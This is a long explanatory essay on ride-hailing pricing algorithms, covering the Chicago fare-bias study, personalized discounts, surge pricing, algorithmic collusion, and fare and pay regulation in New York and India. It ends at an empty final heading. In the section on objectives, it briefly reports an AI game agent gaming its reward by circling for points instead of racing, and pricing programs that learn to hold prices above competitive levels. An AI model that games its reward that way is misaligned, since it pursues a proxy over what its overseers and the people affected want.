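A pricing algorithm can treat groups of riders differently without any data about individuals, because it has the start and end points of each trip. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) looks for such differences in Chicago, which publishes data on ride-hailing trips. The paper combines data from 100 million trips with census survey data on the neighborhoods where riders were picked up and dropped off.

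For each characteristic, such as the share of residents who aren't white, Pandey and Caliskan compared fares between two groups of neighborhoods. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. They then combined the results across the city.

Fares were higher in neighborhoods with younger residents (by 0.69 on this scale), more nonwhite residents (0.32), more poverty (0.28) or more educated residents (0.24). Pandey and Caliskan say that demand can't explain the higher fares in nonwhite and poor neighborhoods. They ask whether driver bonuses elsewhere leave those neighborhoods short of drivers, which would raise fares through surge pricing.

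Lyft told Consumer Reports that the study was "deeply flawed" because it used neighborhood demographics instead of driver data. Driver data would help show whether a shortage of drivers caused the higher fares. Neighborhood data also can't show whether a Black rider and a white rider at the same address would see different prices. But the pattern remains, and people who live in those neighborhoods pay the higher fares whatever the cause. Uber said the study left out trip purpose, time of day and land use, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Respond to Algorithmic Bias Study*.

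Another problem is how the study measured price. VentureBeat's *Researchers find racial discrimination in dynamic pricing algorithms* reports that it compared fares per mile, which are usually higher on short trips. At the published rates in the earlier example ($2 to start, $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute), a 2-mile trip that takes 6 minutes costs $2.60 a mile, while a 10-mile trip that takes 20 minutes costs $1.60. If people in one neighborhood take shorter trips, they will pay more per mile even when everyone has the same rates. The data also don't separate Uber from Lyft, so the study can't show how either company's algorithm behaves.

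Uber also charges more for trips to and from expensive hotels, according to research cited by Consumer Reports. A destination can be a clue to how much a rider is willing to pay, so a fare based partly on destination can work somewhat like a personalized one. Such a fare would still be consistent with Lyft's promise that riders with the same pickup, destination and timing see the same base fare.

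### Who gains from personalized prices

Personalized discounts can benefit everyone or let the platform charge some riders more. Suppose a trip costs the platform $10 to provide, including the driver's pay. Three riders would pay at most $32, $22 and $14.

| | One fare for everyone | A discount for the third rider | A higher base fare, with discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rider pays | $22 | $22 | $32 |
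| Second rider pays | $22 | $22 | $22, after $10 off |
| Third rider pays | No trip | $13, after $9 off | $13, after $19 off |
| Platform profit | $24 | $27 | $37 |
| Rider surplus | $10 | $11 | $1 |

If the platform has to charge everyone the same fare, it earns the most at $22, and the third rider doesn't take the trip. Offering that rider a $9 discount benefits both the rider and the platform and costs the other riders nothing. But once the platform can target discounts, it may also raise the base fare to $32. The second rider is then shown a $10 discount but still pays $22, while the first rider pays $10 more than before.

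In the last column, all three riders have the same base fare, and promotions only reduce it. The platform could truthfully say that it doesn't personalize base fares and still charge each rider a different price based on what that rider is willing to pay. *Personalized pricing and competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2023) notes that companies often conceal personalized prices as discounts to avoid a backlash. To know which column describes Uber or Lyft, researchers would need to see how base fares changed as the companies expanded their promotions, after allowing for insurance and other costs.

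The best-known evidence in favor of personalized prices comes from outside ride-hailing. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. In 2015 the company showed 7,867 prospective business customers one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to predict how each business would respond to different prices, based on the details it gave when registering, such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered.

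| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted share who buy | Predicted revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Raising the single price from $99 to $327 accounted for the study's 55 percent profit gain. Personalization added another 19 percent, or 8 percent with the cap. Consumer Reports attributes the 55 percent gain to personalization, which it says could also lower prices for more than 60 percent of customers. Those customers paid less than $327, but every personalized price was higher than the original $99.

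Personalized prices left customers as a group worse off, even compared with the $327 price. An earlier draft, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), puts the fall in their total surplus at 23 percent compared with that price and 47 percent compared with the original price. Most customers gained, but those who paid more lost more in total than the others gained. Those who paid more tended to be bigger businesses, with about 20 employees compared with 10, so someone who gives more weight to smaller businesses' gains could still prefer personalized prices. A second experiment with new customers confirmed that personalized prices raised profits.

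CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that personalized discounts can likewise help people with less money, because poorer people are often more sensitive to price. Castillo's Houston results partly support this, since riders from richer neighborhoods were less sensitive to fares. But a rider may also accept a high fare because they have no alternative. Forsyth, the blind rider near Las Vegas, might get fewer discounts than a wealthier person who could easily drive.

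The size of ZipRecruiter's gains may not carry over to rides either. Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, while another ride takes up a driver's time. ZipRecruiter also didn't expect its rivals to respond to higher prices, whereas many riders can open a second app. Competition could make personalization good for riders, because each company can offer discounts to the other's regular customers without cutting fares for everyone.

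Riders can save money by comparing Uber and Lyft. In a February 2025 audit of New York prices, NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* found an average difference of $3.50 between the two companies on rides that cost $24.61 on average. The median difference was only 47 cents, so neither company was much cheaper overall. A rider has to check both apps each time to find the lower fare, and when discounts are personalized, another rider's experience does little to help predict which app will be cheaper.

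## How the algorithm's objective departs from what riders and drivers value

A pricing algorithm can miss the goal its owner set, or reach it and still produce results that riders and drivers would reject. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat both as misalignment, meaning a gap between the reward a system maximizes and what the people it affects value.

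During the 2014 Sydney siege, Uber's algorithm raised fares as it was designed to, but the company soon apologized for the result. A program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game failed in the same way. Its designers wanted it to race but rewarded it with the game's points, so it learned to score highly by circling around some targets and never finished the race.

British drivers protested when separate pricing reached London in 2023, but Uber kept it. A company usually changes its algorithm when it discovers a result it considers a fault. If it keeps the algorithm, it either wanted the result or accepts it for the sake of something else. Uber hasn't published its objective, so its conduct is some of the best evidence available. On driver pay, that conduct suggests that the algorithm meets Uber's goal. If so, engineering that helps the algorithm meet its goal better won't help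 people who object to the goal itself.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

*RideGym* (2026), which describes a standard interface for ride-sharing simulations, contains a typical reward for assigning orders to cars. Slightly simplified, each order adds

a fixed amount + b × distance × passengers − c × expected travel time − d × delay to riders already in the car.

The formula's distance term represents the platform's revenue. The formula also includes passengers' time because unhappy passengers may leave the platform. It has no term for drivers' pay or standby time, so an hour of a driver's waiting does not itself lower the value that the algorithm maximizes.

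This can make a harmful decision look harmless. Suppose there are 100 drivers, with the same trip length and pickup formula as in the "wild goose chase" example. Riders request 120 trips an hour no matter how long they wait, and drivers earn $15 a trip.

| | 100 drivers | 130 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Idle drivers | 54 | 87 |
| Pickup time | 8.2 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| Average driver earnings per hour | $18.00 | $13.85 |
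| Total paid to drivers per hour | $1,800 | $1,800 |

Recruiting 30 more drivers saves riders a total of about 212 minutes of waiting each hour, worth $212 at the dollar a minute assumed in that example. If the new drivers could have earned $10 an hour elsewhere, they give up a total of $300 an hour, so recruiting them does more harm than good. But the platform's total pay to drivers doesn't change, and it gains if shorter waits attract a few more riders.

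In the UK audit by Binns and colleagues, extra standby time accounted for most of the drop in drivers' hourly pay. An objective that counts only trips would ignore this loss, whether pricing or recruitment caused the extra standby. Uber's matching algorithm does steer drivers away from places where they tend to sit idle. That helps when drivers are in the wrong place, but much less when there are too many drivers overall.

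### Accepted trips as a proxy for satisfaction

A platform can count accepted trips far more easily than it can learn whether riders and drivers think they got a fair deal. Uber says US drivers can decline any request without penalty, and that they decline or ignore a significant share. Accepting a trip is therefore a real choice, but it depends on what other options the driver has.

Suppose a driver could earn $12 elsewhere in the time a trip takes, and the platform pays $14. The driver accepts and has a surplus of $2. Then a rival app stops operating in the city, and the driver's best alternative falls to $8. If the platform now pays $10, the driver still accepts and still has a surplus of $2, but earns $4 less than before. Neither the acceptance rate nor driver surplus shows the loss. The same problem arises with riders who have no other way to travel.

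Asking people what they value works only if they are asked the right question. Uber cites a 2024 poll in which 90 percent of its riders named reliability and price transparency as the most important reasons for using the service. A rider can value knowing the fare in advance and still disapprove of how Uber calculates it.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in employment contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis, so mechanics have a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. The shop may do better with a weaker reward for each repair. Similarly, a platform that can't measure whether drivers consider their pay fair might put less weight on filling every request at the lowest pay drivers will accept.

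### From growth to margin

A company can also change its pricing algorithm's goal. Castillo's Houston estimates suggest that in 2017 Uber gave up current profit to keep riders coming back. Uber (2020) reported an operating loss of $8.6 billion for 2019, though more than half of it was stock-based pay, mostly triggered by the company's stock market listing. Its chief executive, Khosrowshahi, announced that "the era of growth at all costs is over." In 2025 Uber made an operating profit of $5.6 billion.

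The change in the ride business itself was smaller. In the last quarter of 2019 it already earned 5.5 percent of gross bookings, or $1.10 on $20, before interest, tax, depreciation, stock-based pay and company-wide overheads. In 2025 it earned 8.1 percent, or $1.62 on $20, on a similar measure. Lyft (2026) reported an increase from 2.4 percent of bookings in 2024 to 2.9 percent in 2025, using a measure that subtracts most overheads.

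Uber's ride revenue rose from 22.6 percent of bookings in late 2019 to 30.4 percent in 2025, but this overstates the increase in Uber's share of fares because in some countries the company now counts the whole fare as revenue and drivers' pay as a cost.

Both companies' accounts show that they now keep more profit from each dollar of bookings, but this doesn't establish that either one changed its pricing objective. Uber attributes its rising margin to operating leverage, meaning that costs grow more slowly than sales as a business expands. A company can improve its margin this way without raising fares.

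If the owner does start to care less about the future, prices get worse for both riders and drivers. In the example town, a monopolist that stopped counting the $10 of later profit from each ride would raise the fare from $32 to $35 and cut pay from $12 to $10.

### The same goal with more control

Riders and drivers can also lose when the objective stays the same but the algorithm sets more prices. Under a fixed commission, the town's monopolist can't cut pay without also cutting the fare, which protects drivers even though the objective doesn't include their interests. When the monopolist can set the fare and pay separately, the same objective leads to a higher fare and lower pay.

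Personalized discounts have a similar effect when they let the platform raise the base fare. A company can therefore say truthfully that its goal has never changed, even as riders and drivers get worse terms. The extra control can also make new trips possible, and the objective determines whether the algorithm uses it that way or at the expense of riders and drivers.

### Learning from its own effects

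An algorithm trained on past trips learns partly from the effects of its own earlier decisions. Suppose people in a neighborhood would request 20 rides an hour if pickups took 5 minutes, but request only 8 because pickups take 15. An algorithm trained on those requests predicts demand for 8 rides an hour. The platform sends its drivers elsewhere, pickups stay slow, and the forecast appears accurate the next week.

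Experiments, like those behind Uber's incentive budget, can break the loop. If the platform kept more drivers in the neighborhood for a few weeks, it would discover the other 12 requests. A company that relied only on past records could keep underserving the neighborhood without anyone deciding to.

### Drivers who log off together

Drivers can take advantage of surge pricing because it responds to the number of available drivers. They can switch off their apps together to create a shortage, wait for the fare to rise and then log back in. News reports described drivers doing this at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, DC.

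*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch et al., 2020) models the decision as a game between two drivers. The table applies the paper's formulas to a $10 base fare and a surge fee of up to $5. It shows each driver's average earnings when there are 1.2 or 1.8 riders for the two of them, assuming that a higher fare doesn't put riders off and that drivers keep the whole fare.

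| | 1.2 riders | 1.8 riders |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 each | $9.00 each |
| One logs off: the driver still online | $10.83 | $12.22 |
| One logs off: the driver who logged off | $2.17 | $9.78 |
| Both log off | $9.00 each | $13.50 each |

With 1.2 riders, both drivers would earn more by logging off together, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it protects riders. With 1.8 riders, a driver who logs off is still likely to get a trip afterward, so logging off pays whatever the other driver does. If higher fares deter riders, drivers risk getting no trip, and logging off pays less often.

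Schröder and colleagues looked for the behavior in about 28 million Uber price estimates they collected for 137 routes in 59 urban areas in May and June 2019. At Reagan National, fares spiked repeatedly in the evenings, with no apparent link to the passenger capacity of arriving planes. The researchers found similar spikes on routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They consider log-offs a likely cause but couldn't observe the drivers. A pricing algorithm that overcorrects for small shortages might also produce repeated spikes.

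Surge pricing is meant to bring drivers onto the road, but it has the opposite effect when drivers stay offline to trigger it. A platform that takes a fixed commission is hurt less than one might expect, because it also earns more from each inflated fare. Riders pay for both the drivers' and the platform's extra earnings. When the platform sets rider fares and driver pay separately, drivers gain only if it passes some of the surge on to them.

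A lower cap on surge fees doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the table's example, a cap of $2 would make staying online the better choice in both columns. But Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap could have the opposite effect where riders are very sensitive to price. A likely reason is that a large surge would drive those riders away and leave the drivers with nothing, while a small one would not.

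### Competing algorithms and high prices

When two companies' pricing algorithms learn from experience, they may settle on high prices without anyone agreeing to it. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), which *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) calls seminal. They had simple reinforcement learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, and the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices in response, so undercutting wasn't profitable.

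Later studies disagree about how easily this happens. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last even when no program punishes a rival for undercutting, so a regulator who looks only for punishment could miss such cases. According to research cited in the same paper, programs that learn only from prices they have charged can keep prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also estimate what other prices would have earned end up competing.

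*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) is more skeptical. It treats designers' choice of settings as part of the game and finds that prices are nearly competitive when each designer chooses the best settings for themselves. High prices then require designers to coordinate their settings, which the paper considers explicit collusion. In online retail, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds evidence that prices might be lower when sellers' algorithms both set prices and bid for advertising.

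*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study of German gas stations. In places with just two competing stations, margins rose 28 percent after both adopted pricing software. Stations without a local competitor didn't change their prices after adopting the software. If better demand prediction explained the increase, prices should have risen at those stations too.

None of these studies is about ride-hailing. The US market has some of the conditions that worry economists, since two companies hold nearly all of it and both set prices by algorithm. But ride fares change constantly and many riders get personal discounts, so neither company can easily tell when the other has undercut it. The recent rise in both companies' platform fees could reflect weaker competition, but it has other possible explanations. Researchers could copy the German comparison by checking whether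 new pricing software raised fares or cut pay more in cities with two platforms than in cities with one.

US law might offer little remedy if a ride-hailing pricing algorithm were found to have learned to keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the legal definition of collusion requires an agreement, so high prices set by independent algorithms that never communicate are generally legal.

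### Adding riders and drivers to the objective

A platform could include riders and drivers in its objective directly:

objective = platform profit + r × rider surplus + d × driver surplus.

The algorithm maximizes profit when both weights are 0 and total surplus when both are 1. The table shows what the town's monopolist would do with both weights at one half, and what it would do if it maximized profit but had to pay drivers at least $15 a ride. The monopolist's profit equals the revenue it keeps.

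| Objective | Fare | Pay | Rides | Rider surplus | Driver surplus | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | $35.00 | $10.00 | 30 | $225 | $150 | $750 |
| Half weight on riders and drivers | $30.00 | $13.33 | 40 | $400 | $267 | $667 |
| Profit, with pay of at least $15 | $32.50 | $15.00 | 35 | $306 | $321 | $613 |

All columns from rides onward are per hour, and the last row assumes that the rides go to the drivers willing to accept the lowest pay.

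The half weights cost the platform $83 an hour, or 11 percent of its revenue, and bring riders and drivers $292. The minimum pay costs it $137.50, or 18 percent, and helps drivers most. Riders also gain, because the platform can no longer hold down every driver's pay by serving fewer riders. This depends on the platform having no rival. If competition had already raised pay to $20, a minimum of $25 would reduce the number of rides. A minimum per ride also doesn't address standby. At $15, drivers would be willing to serve 45 rides an hour, but riders request only 35.

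Nobody can measure surplus exactly. Castillo's estimate of how much riders gained from surge pricing fell by almost half between a draft and the published paper. An algorithm that relied on such estimates could score well on its own measure and still serve riders and drivers badly.

Drivers' earnings are easier to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a dispatch system that values each location by the income a driver there can expect for the rest of the day. A two-week test in five cities alternated between this system and the old one every three hours. The new system raised driver income by 1.3 percent. Income rose most in the larger cities, and it did not improve or fell slightly in the smallest.

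More requests also ended in completed trips, so the change probably cost the platform little or no revenue. It made better use of drivers' time without having to take money from anyone. A platform that has already made the easy improvements would have to give up some of its own share to raise drivers' income further, as in the town example.

Some drivers can do poorly even when the average rises. Uber says it may match a driver with a rider who isn't the closest if that leads to a better outcome for users as a whole. *RideSkill* (2026) offers an optional correction, adjustable in strength, that gives drivers with lower past income a better chance at good trips. It uses each driver's total income so far, which works in a simulated fleet where every car runs all day. On a real platform, a driver who had just logged on would look poorer than one who had driven for ten hours, so earnings per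 hour would be a better measure.

Designers also have to choose how to measure fairness to riders. *HCRide* (2025) combines drivers' preferences with fairness to passengers, which it measures by differences in waiting time between and within parts of a city. The differences between areas shrank as the system trained. It was also fairer than versions trained on two other common definitions of fairness, but the comparison used *HCRide*'s own measures. A rider who cares more about fares than waiting times might rank the systems differently.

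### Asking drivers what to measure

Researchers have started to ask drivers what they want from these systems. For *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), nine Uber and Lyft drivers marked up printed screenshots of the apps and suggested changes. Their concerns were about promotions, fares, routes and how the platform allocates trips. *Understanding Driver Agency in RideSharing* (2024) found that drivers wanted control over their working time and passengers, a better way to challenge decisions, and a page where they could meet other drivers.

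These projects are small, and *Rideshare Transparency* wasn't meant to represent drivers in general, but they are useful for finding what an objective has missed. In the Oxford project, drivers' comments led Binns and colleagues to compare pay with and without standby time.

Drivers in these studies could say what mattered to them but could not change a platform's objective. Uber says it regularly reviews its pricing algorithms using feedback from local staff who talk to drivers. This feedback can bring drivers' views to the people who set prices, but the company decides how to respond.

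### Who should choose the weights

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that no reward can cover everything people care about, for much the same reasons that no contract can. The people who write either one can't foresee every situation, some things are too hard to measure, and adding detail takes time and money. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its way. A worker hired to do the same job will walk around the vase, even if the contract never mentions vases, because custom and law fill in what the contract leaves out.

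A person asked to raise fares whenever cars were scarce might have made an exception for a hostage crisis, although Uber's Sydney office defended the fares at first. People can recognize exceptions that nobody wrote down, which is a good reason to let staff overrule a pricing algorithm and to revise its objective as problems emerge.

The interests of riders and drivers would still conflict even if the objective were measured perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen on why individual preferences can't simply add up to a social goal. Someone has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with it.

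Neither riders nor drivers should set prices alone, because each group would use that control much as the company does. In the example town, total surplus is highest when riders pay $20 and drivers receive $20. If drivers owned the platform and maximized their combined gains, they would charge riders $31.25, only $3.75 less than the profit-seeking company charges. If riders owned it and shared the profit among themselves, they would pay drivers $14.29.

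The company has a conflict of interest too, because any weight the algorithm gives to riders' or drivers' interests reduces the company's profit in this example. An elected city government could set the weights, or representatives of riders, drivers and the company could negotiate them. Competition limits how far any owner can push prices, but it doesn't determine how to divide what remains.

Drivers' interests also differ, as the gap between part-time and full-time drivers under surge pricing showed. Using a single weight for driver surplus means valuing a dollar equally for both groups, and full-time drivers may well object.

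## Fare caps and minimum pay rules

Regulators can limit the prices a platform's algorithm produces by capping the rider's fare or setting a minimum for the driver's pay, and let the company maximize what it chooses within those limits. They do this more often than they try to choose the weights in the platform's objective, which is rare. The results depend heavily on how much competition the company faces.

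### The same rule with and without competition

In the example town, riders demand 100 − 2p rides an hour at fare p, and drivers supply 3w rides an hour at pay w. A profit-maximizing monopolist using separate pricing charges riders $35 per ride, pays drivers $10 and provides 30 rides an hour.

Suppose the town caps the fare at $25. At that fare, riders request 50 rides an hour. The platform can no longer gain by serving fewer people at a higher fare, but it still has to raise every driver's pay to provide more rides. Its hourly profit from Q rides is (25 − Q/3) × Q, which peaks at 37.5 rides and pay of $12.50. The cap adds 7.5 rides an hour and leaves 12.5 requests unserved. Even if the platform chose which requests to serve at random, total rider surplus would rise from $225 to about $469 an hour.

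| Market and rule | Fare | Pay | Rides per hour | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, no rule | $35.00 | $10.00 | 30 | None |
| Monopolist, $25 fare cap | $25.00 | $12.50 | 37.5 | 12.5 requests |
| Monopolist, $20 fare cap | $20.00 | $10.00 | 30 | 30 requests |
| Monopolist, $15 pay floor | $32.50 | $15.00 | 35 | Drivers for 10 more rides |
| Monopolist, $25 cap and $15 floor | $25.00 | $15.00 | 45 | 5 requests |
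| Competitive, no rule | $20.00 | $20.00 | 60 | None |
| Competitive, $15 fare cap | $15.00 | $15.00 | 45 | 25 requests |
| Competitive, $25 pay floor | $25.00 | $25.00 | 50 | Drivers for 25 more rides |

Capping the monopolist's fare at $20 produces no more rides than having no rule, because the platform responds by cutting drivers' pay back to $10. A regulator might reasonably aim for that fare because a competitive market would clear at it. The cap that produces the most rides is about $28.57, at which riders request 43 rides and the platform serves them all.

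A cap works better alongside a pay floor. Once the platform has to pay drivers $15, it can't hold pay down by providing fewer rides, and it earns $10 on each ride until it runs out of drivers willing to work for $15. With both rules there are 45 rides, more than with either rule alone.

In a competitive market, fare caps and pay floors reduce the number of rides. A $15 cap cuts rides from 60 to 45 because fewer drivers will work for that pay, and a $25 pay floor cuts rides to 50 because fewer riders will pay the fare needed to cover it.

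These figures ignore the drive to the pickup. Including it makes a low cap riskier, because low fares can set off a "wild goose chase" in which long pickups tie up drivers. In Castillo and colleagues' Manhattan simulation, setting the fare too low did far more harm than setting it too high by the same percentage, so a regulator unsure of the right level has good reason to set a cap on the high side.

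### Emergency caps

New York State's 2014 agreement with Uber based the cap on the company's own recent prices. It applied a state law against price gouging from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were climbing, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*. The agreement took effect immediately and was to run for three years. It covered "abnormal disruptions of the market", which include extreme weather, power shortages, strikes, civil disorder and war, according to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*.

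The emergency cap is the highest price Uber charged in the previous 60 days, after excluding the three highest prices from different days. If the multiplier peaked at 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.4 on the four most expensive days, the cap would be 2.4, and a trip with a standard fare of $20 could cost up to $48. The cap covered UberX and three premium services, as the Associated Press reported in *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014), and Uber agreed to announce a similar nationwide policy.

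The formula is easy to check and prevents the most extreme fares. Leaving out the three highest-priced days also stops one unusually expensive night from raising the cap for the next two months. But the cap depends on how busy the city has been, not on the emergency itself. A storm after two quiet months would bring a lower cap than one after a run of sold-out concerts, even if it flooded roads and made driving slow and dangerous.

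An emergency cap can also reduce the number of rides. Suppose an evacuation raises the town's demand to 180 − 2p. A competitive market would clear at $36, with 108 rides an hour. A $30 cap would save each passenger $6, but drivers would provide only 90 rides an hour, leaving 30 requests unmet. Someone left behind in an evacuation may lose far more than the others save. This risk is a reason to allow some surge, as New South Wales does in its agreement with Uber, or to have the company or the government pay drivers extra while the fare stays capped.

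Setting fares and drivers' pay separately makes it easier for a platform to raise pay while fares are capped. Under the fixed commission of 2014, a cap on fares also limited drivers' pay. A platform can now hold the fare at $30, pay the driver $36 and cover the $6 difference itself, but a rule that caps only the fare doesn't require it to pay drivers more.

### India's maximum, minimum and driver's share

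India limits ride-hailing fares every day. In July 2025, its road transport ministry issued the Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines, which apply to companies such as Uber and its Indian rivals Ola and Rapido. Gandhi reports in *Govt permits surge fares of up to 2x base rate* that the guidelines let platforms charge up to twice the base fare at peak hours, up from 1.5 times. At other hours, the fare must be at least half the base fare. Drivers who use their own vehicles must receive at least 80 percent of the fare.

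Each state sets its own base fare for each type of vehicle, and this base matters as much as the multiplier. If a state sets a base of ₹200 for a trip, a platform can charge between ₹100 and ₹400. If the state sets ₹150, the limits are ₹75 and ₹300. A high base fare can make the cap irrelevant. In the example town, a base of $18 would allow fares of up to $36, so the cap would not affect the monopolist, which prefers to charge $35.

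The driver's share would have a much larger effect there, because it works like a fixed commission of 20 percent. The monopolist would charge $25, as it did under the 25 percent commission, and drivers would get $20 a ride. The platform would provide 50 rides an hour instead of 30, so the rule helps riders even though it covers only driver pay. The example assumes that the platform has no other costs and can't avoid the rule by, for instance, charging a separate fee that doesn't count as part of the fare.

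The ministry gave states three months to adopt the guidelines, though states can set different rules. Maharashtra published draft rules and invited comments until October 17, 2025. The draft would cap surge fares at 1.5 times the base fare and discounts at 25 percent of it, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms*. With a base fare of ₹200, fares could range from ₹150 to ₹300. The draft followed July protests by drivers in Mumbai, the state capital, who wanted the same fares as the city's black-and-yellow taxis.

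A high minimum fare protects drivers and taxis from price wars, but it also rules out some discounts that would help everyone. In the earlier example of three riders with different budgets, the third would pay at most $14 for a trip that others took at $22. If $22 were the base fare, Maharashtra's draft would set a minimum of $16.50, and that rider would not take the trip. The national minimum of $11 would allow the $13 offer that benefited both the rider and the platform.

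Outlook Business reports that the Maharashtra draft also entitles drivers to at least 95 percent of the base fare, rather than a share of the fare charged. On a ₹300 surge fare with a ₹200 base, a driver would be guaranteed ₹190, or 63 percent of what the rider paid, compared with ₹240 under the national rule. On a ₹150 discounted fare, the guarantee would still be ₹190, and the platform would have to add ₹40. A guarantee tied to the base fare makes pay more predictable but gives drivers no right to a share of the surge.

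### Tips before the trip

A fare cap doesn't by itself settle what a platform may ask riders to add to the fare. In 2025 Uber let riders in India tip ₹50, ₹75 or ₹100 while booking in its app, and told them a driver might then be more likely to accept. It said drivers received the whole tip and riders couldn't change it later, according to Outlook Business' *After Uber, Ola and Rapido Face CCPA Investigation Over Advance Tipping*. Rapido said its own tipping option appeared only when no driver had accepted within 30 seconds, The Tatva reported.

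A tip of this kind works like a surge price that the rider chooses. It can attract a driver when the fare alone is too low for anyone to accept, but it can also take the total past a cap. In the competitive town with a $15 cap, riders who added $5 would bring the number of rides back from 45 to 60, but they would again pay $20 per ride, as if there were no cap. A government that wants its cap to hold therefore has to decide what to do about tips.

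India's Central Consumer Protection Authority sent notices to the platforms in May 2025, but the prompts for advance tips were still in use more than a month later, according to Telangana Today's *Advance tipping still active on ride apps, ignoring govt notice* (2025). In a November 2025 LocalCircles survey cited by Outlook Business, 78 percent of app-based taxi users said they had seen repeated pop-ups for tips, subscriptions and add-ons, even after declining them.

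On August 11, 2026, the road transport ministry wrote to all platforms. Its letter, *Compliance with Clause 14.15 of the Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines, 2025* (2026), quotes the rule that an app may show a tipping feature only after the journey and that the driver must get the full amount. The ministry read the clause broadly. It told platforms to remove any message, add-on or payment option that gives the impression, true or not, that paying more could improve a rider's chance of getting a car, waiting time or quality of service.

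The consumer authority objected to apps pressuring riders as well as to false claims. On September 15 it fined Rapido ₹10 lakh (one million rupees). According to Prokerala's *CCPA fines Rapido Rs 10 lakh for misleading prompts, dark patterns* (2026), the authority found that after a rider had booked at the quoted fare, the app could report that drivers weren't accepting ₹60 and suggest adding ₹10, ₹20 or ₹30. The price slider turned green as the rider raised the fare and red or orange as the rider lowered it, and it had more room to go up than down. The authority classed the practice as "confirm shaming", a manipulative design that makes people feel bad about saying no. In November it fined Ola the same amount and ordered the company to drop its tipping feature, according to Hindustan Times' *CCPA fines Ola ₹10 lakh for pre-ride tips* (2026).

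The authority said the tip prompts created a false impression that paying more would get a ride faster. Data supplied by a smaller platform, Namma Yatri, seem to support this. TaxGuru's *Namma Yatri Case* (2026) reports that the platform's rides with extra fare had longer average pickup times and lower driver acceptance than its ordinary rides. But riders are most likely to add money when cars are scarce and pickups are already slow, so the same pattern would appear even if every tip had helped. Showing the option to a random half of riders in the same conditions would have shown whether the tips worked. The authority closed the case after Namma Yatri removed the feature.

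The argument against the prompts holds even if they are true. Riders see a surge fare before they commit, while Rapido's suggestions came after the rider had accepted ₹60 and was waiting. Adding ₹30 brings the price to 1.5 times the quote, which the national guidelines may well have allowed as a surge. Under the ban, platforms can still charge that much at peak hours, within the cap, as long as they quote it at the start.

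### New York City's pay formula

A minimum per trip doesn't by itself pay drivers for standby time, so New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission built waiting into its formula when the rules took effect in February 2019. The formula, as revised in the commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), is

minimum pay = miles × rate per mile ÷ distance utilization + minutes × rate per minute ÷ time utilization.

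Time utilization here is the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger in the car, excluding the drive to the pickup. Distance utilization is the same share for miles. Dividing by utilization makes the pay for each trip also cover the time and miles without a passenger. In the commission's example, drivers carry passengers for half of their logged-in time, so a trip that would pay $20 at the basic rates has to pay $40.

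The commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) lists the rates from March 1, 2026, for a car that isn't wheelchair accessible as $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute after the division. The calculation for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes is as follows.

| Part of the trip | Basic rate | Utilization | Rate after division | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 miles | $0.879 | 68.5% | $1.283 | $9.62 |
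| 30 minutes | $0.363 | 53.3% | $0.681 | $20.43 |
| Total | | | | $30.05 |

Without the division, the trip would pay about $17.48, so more than 40 percent of the minimum covers time and miles without a passenger.

The rate per mile is meant to cover drivers' car expenses. For the 2025 revision, the economist James Parrott surveyed drivers and combined their answers with public data. Uber and Lyft objected that his model treated cars as nearly worthless once their loans were paid off. The commission agreed to count a trade-in value of $7,200 for a gas car and $10,800 for an electric one, which lowered the recommended rate from 87.1 to 85 cents. A study by HR&A Advisors for Uber had reached figures similar to Parrott's for fuel and insurance but put the cost of buying a car at about half his estimate.

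A single per-mile rate favors drivers who own their cars over those who rent. Parrott estimates that a gas car costs $0.753 a mile to own and $1.028 a mile to rent. Over 1,000 miles, the 85-cent rate pays an owner $97 more than the car costs and a renter $178 less. The city has stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licenses, and the commission says this has expanded the rental market. If the scarcity of licenses lets rental car owners charge more, part of any increase in driver pay may go to them.

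### How the formula led to lockouts

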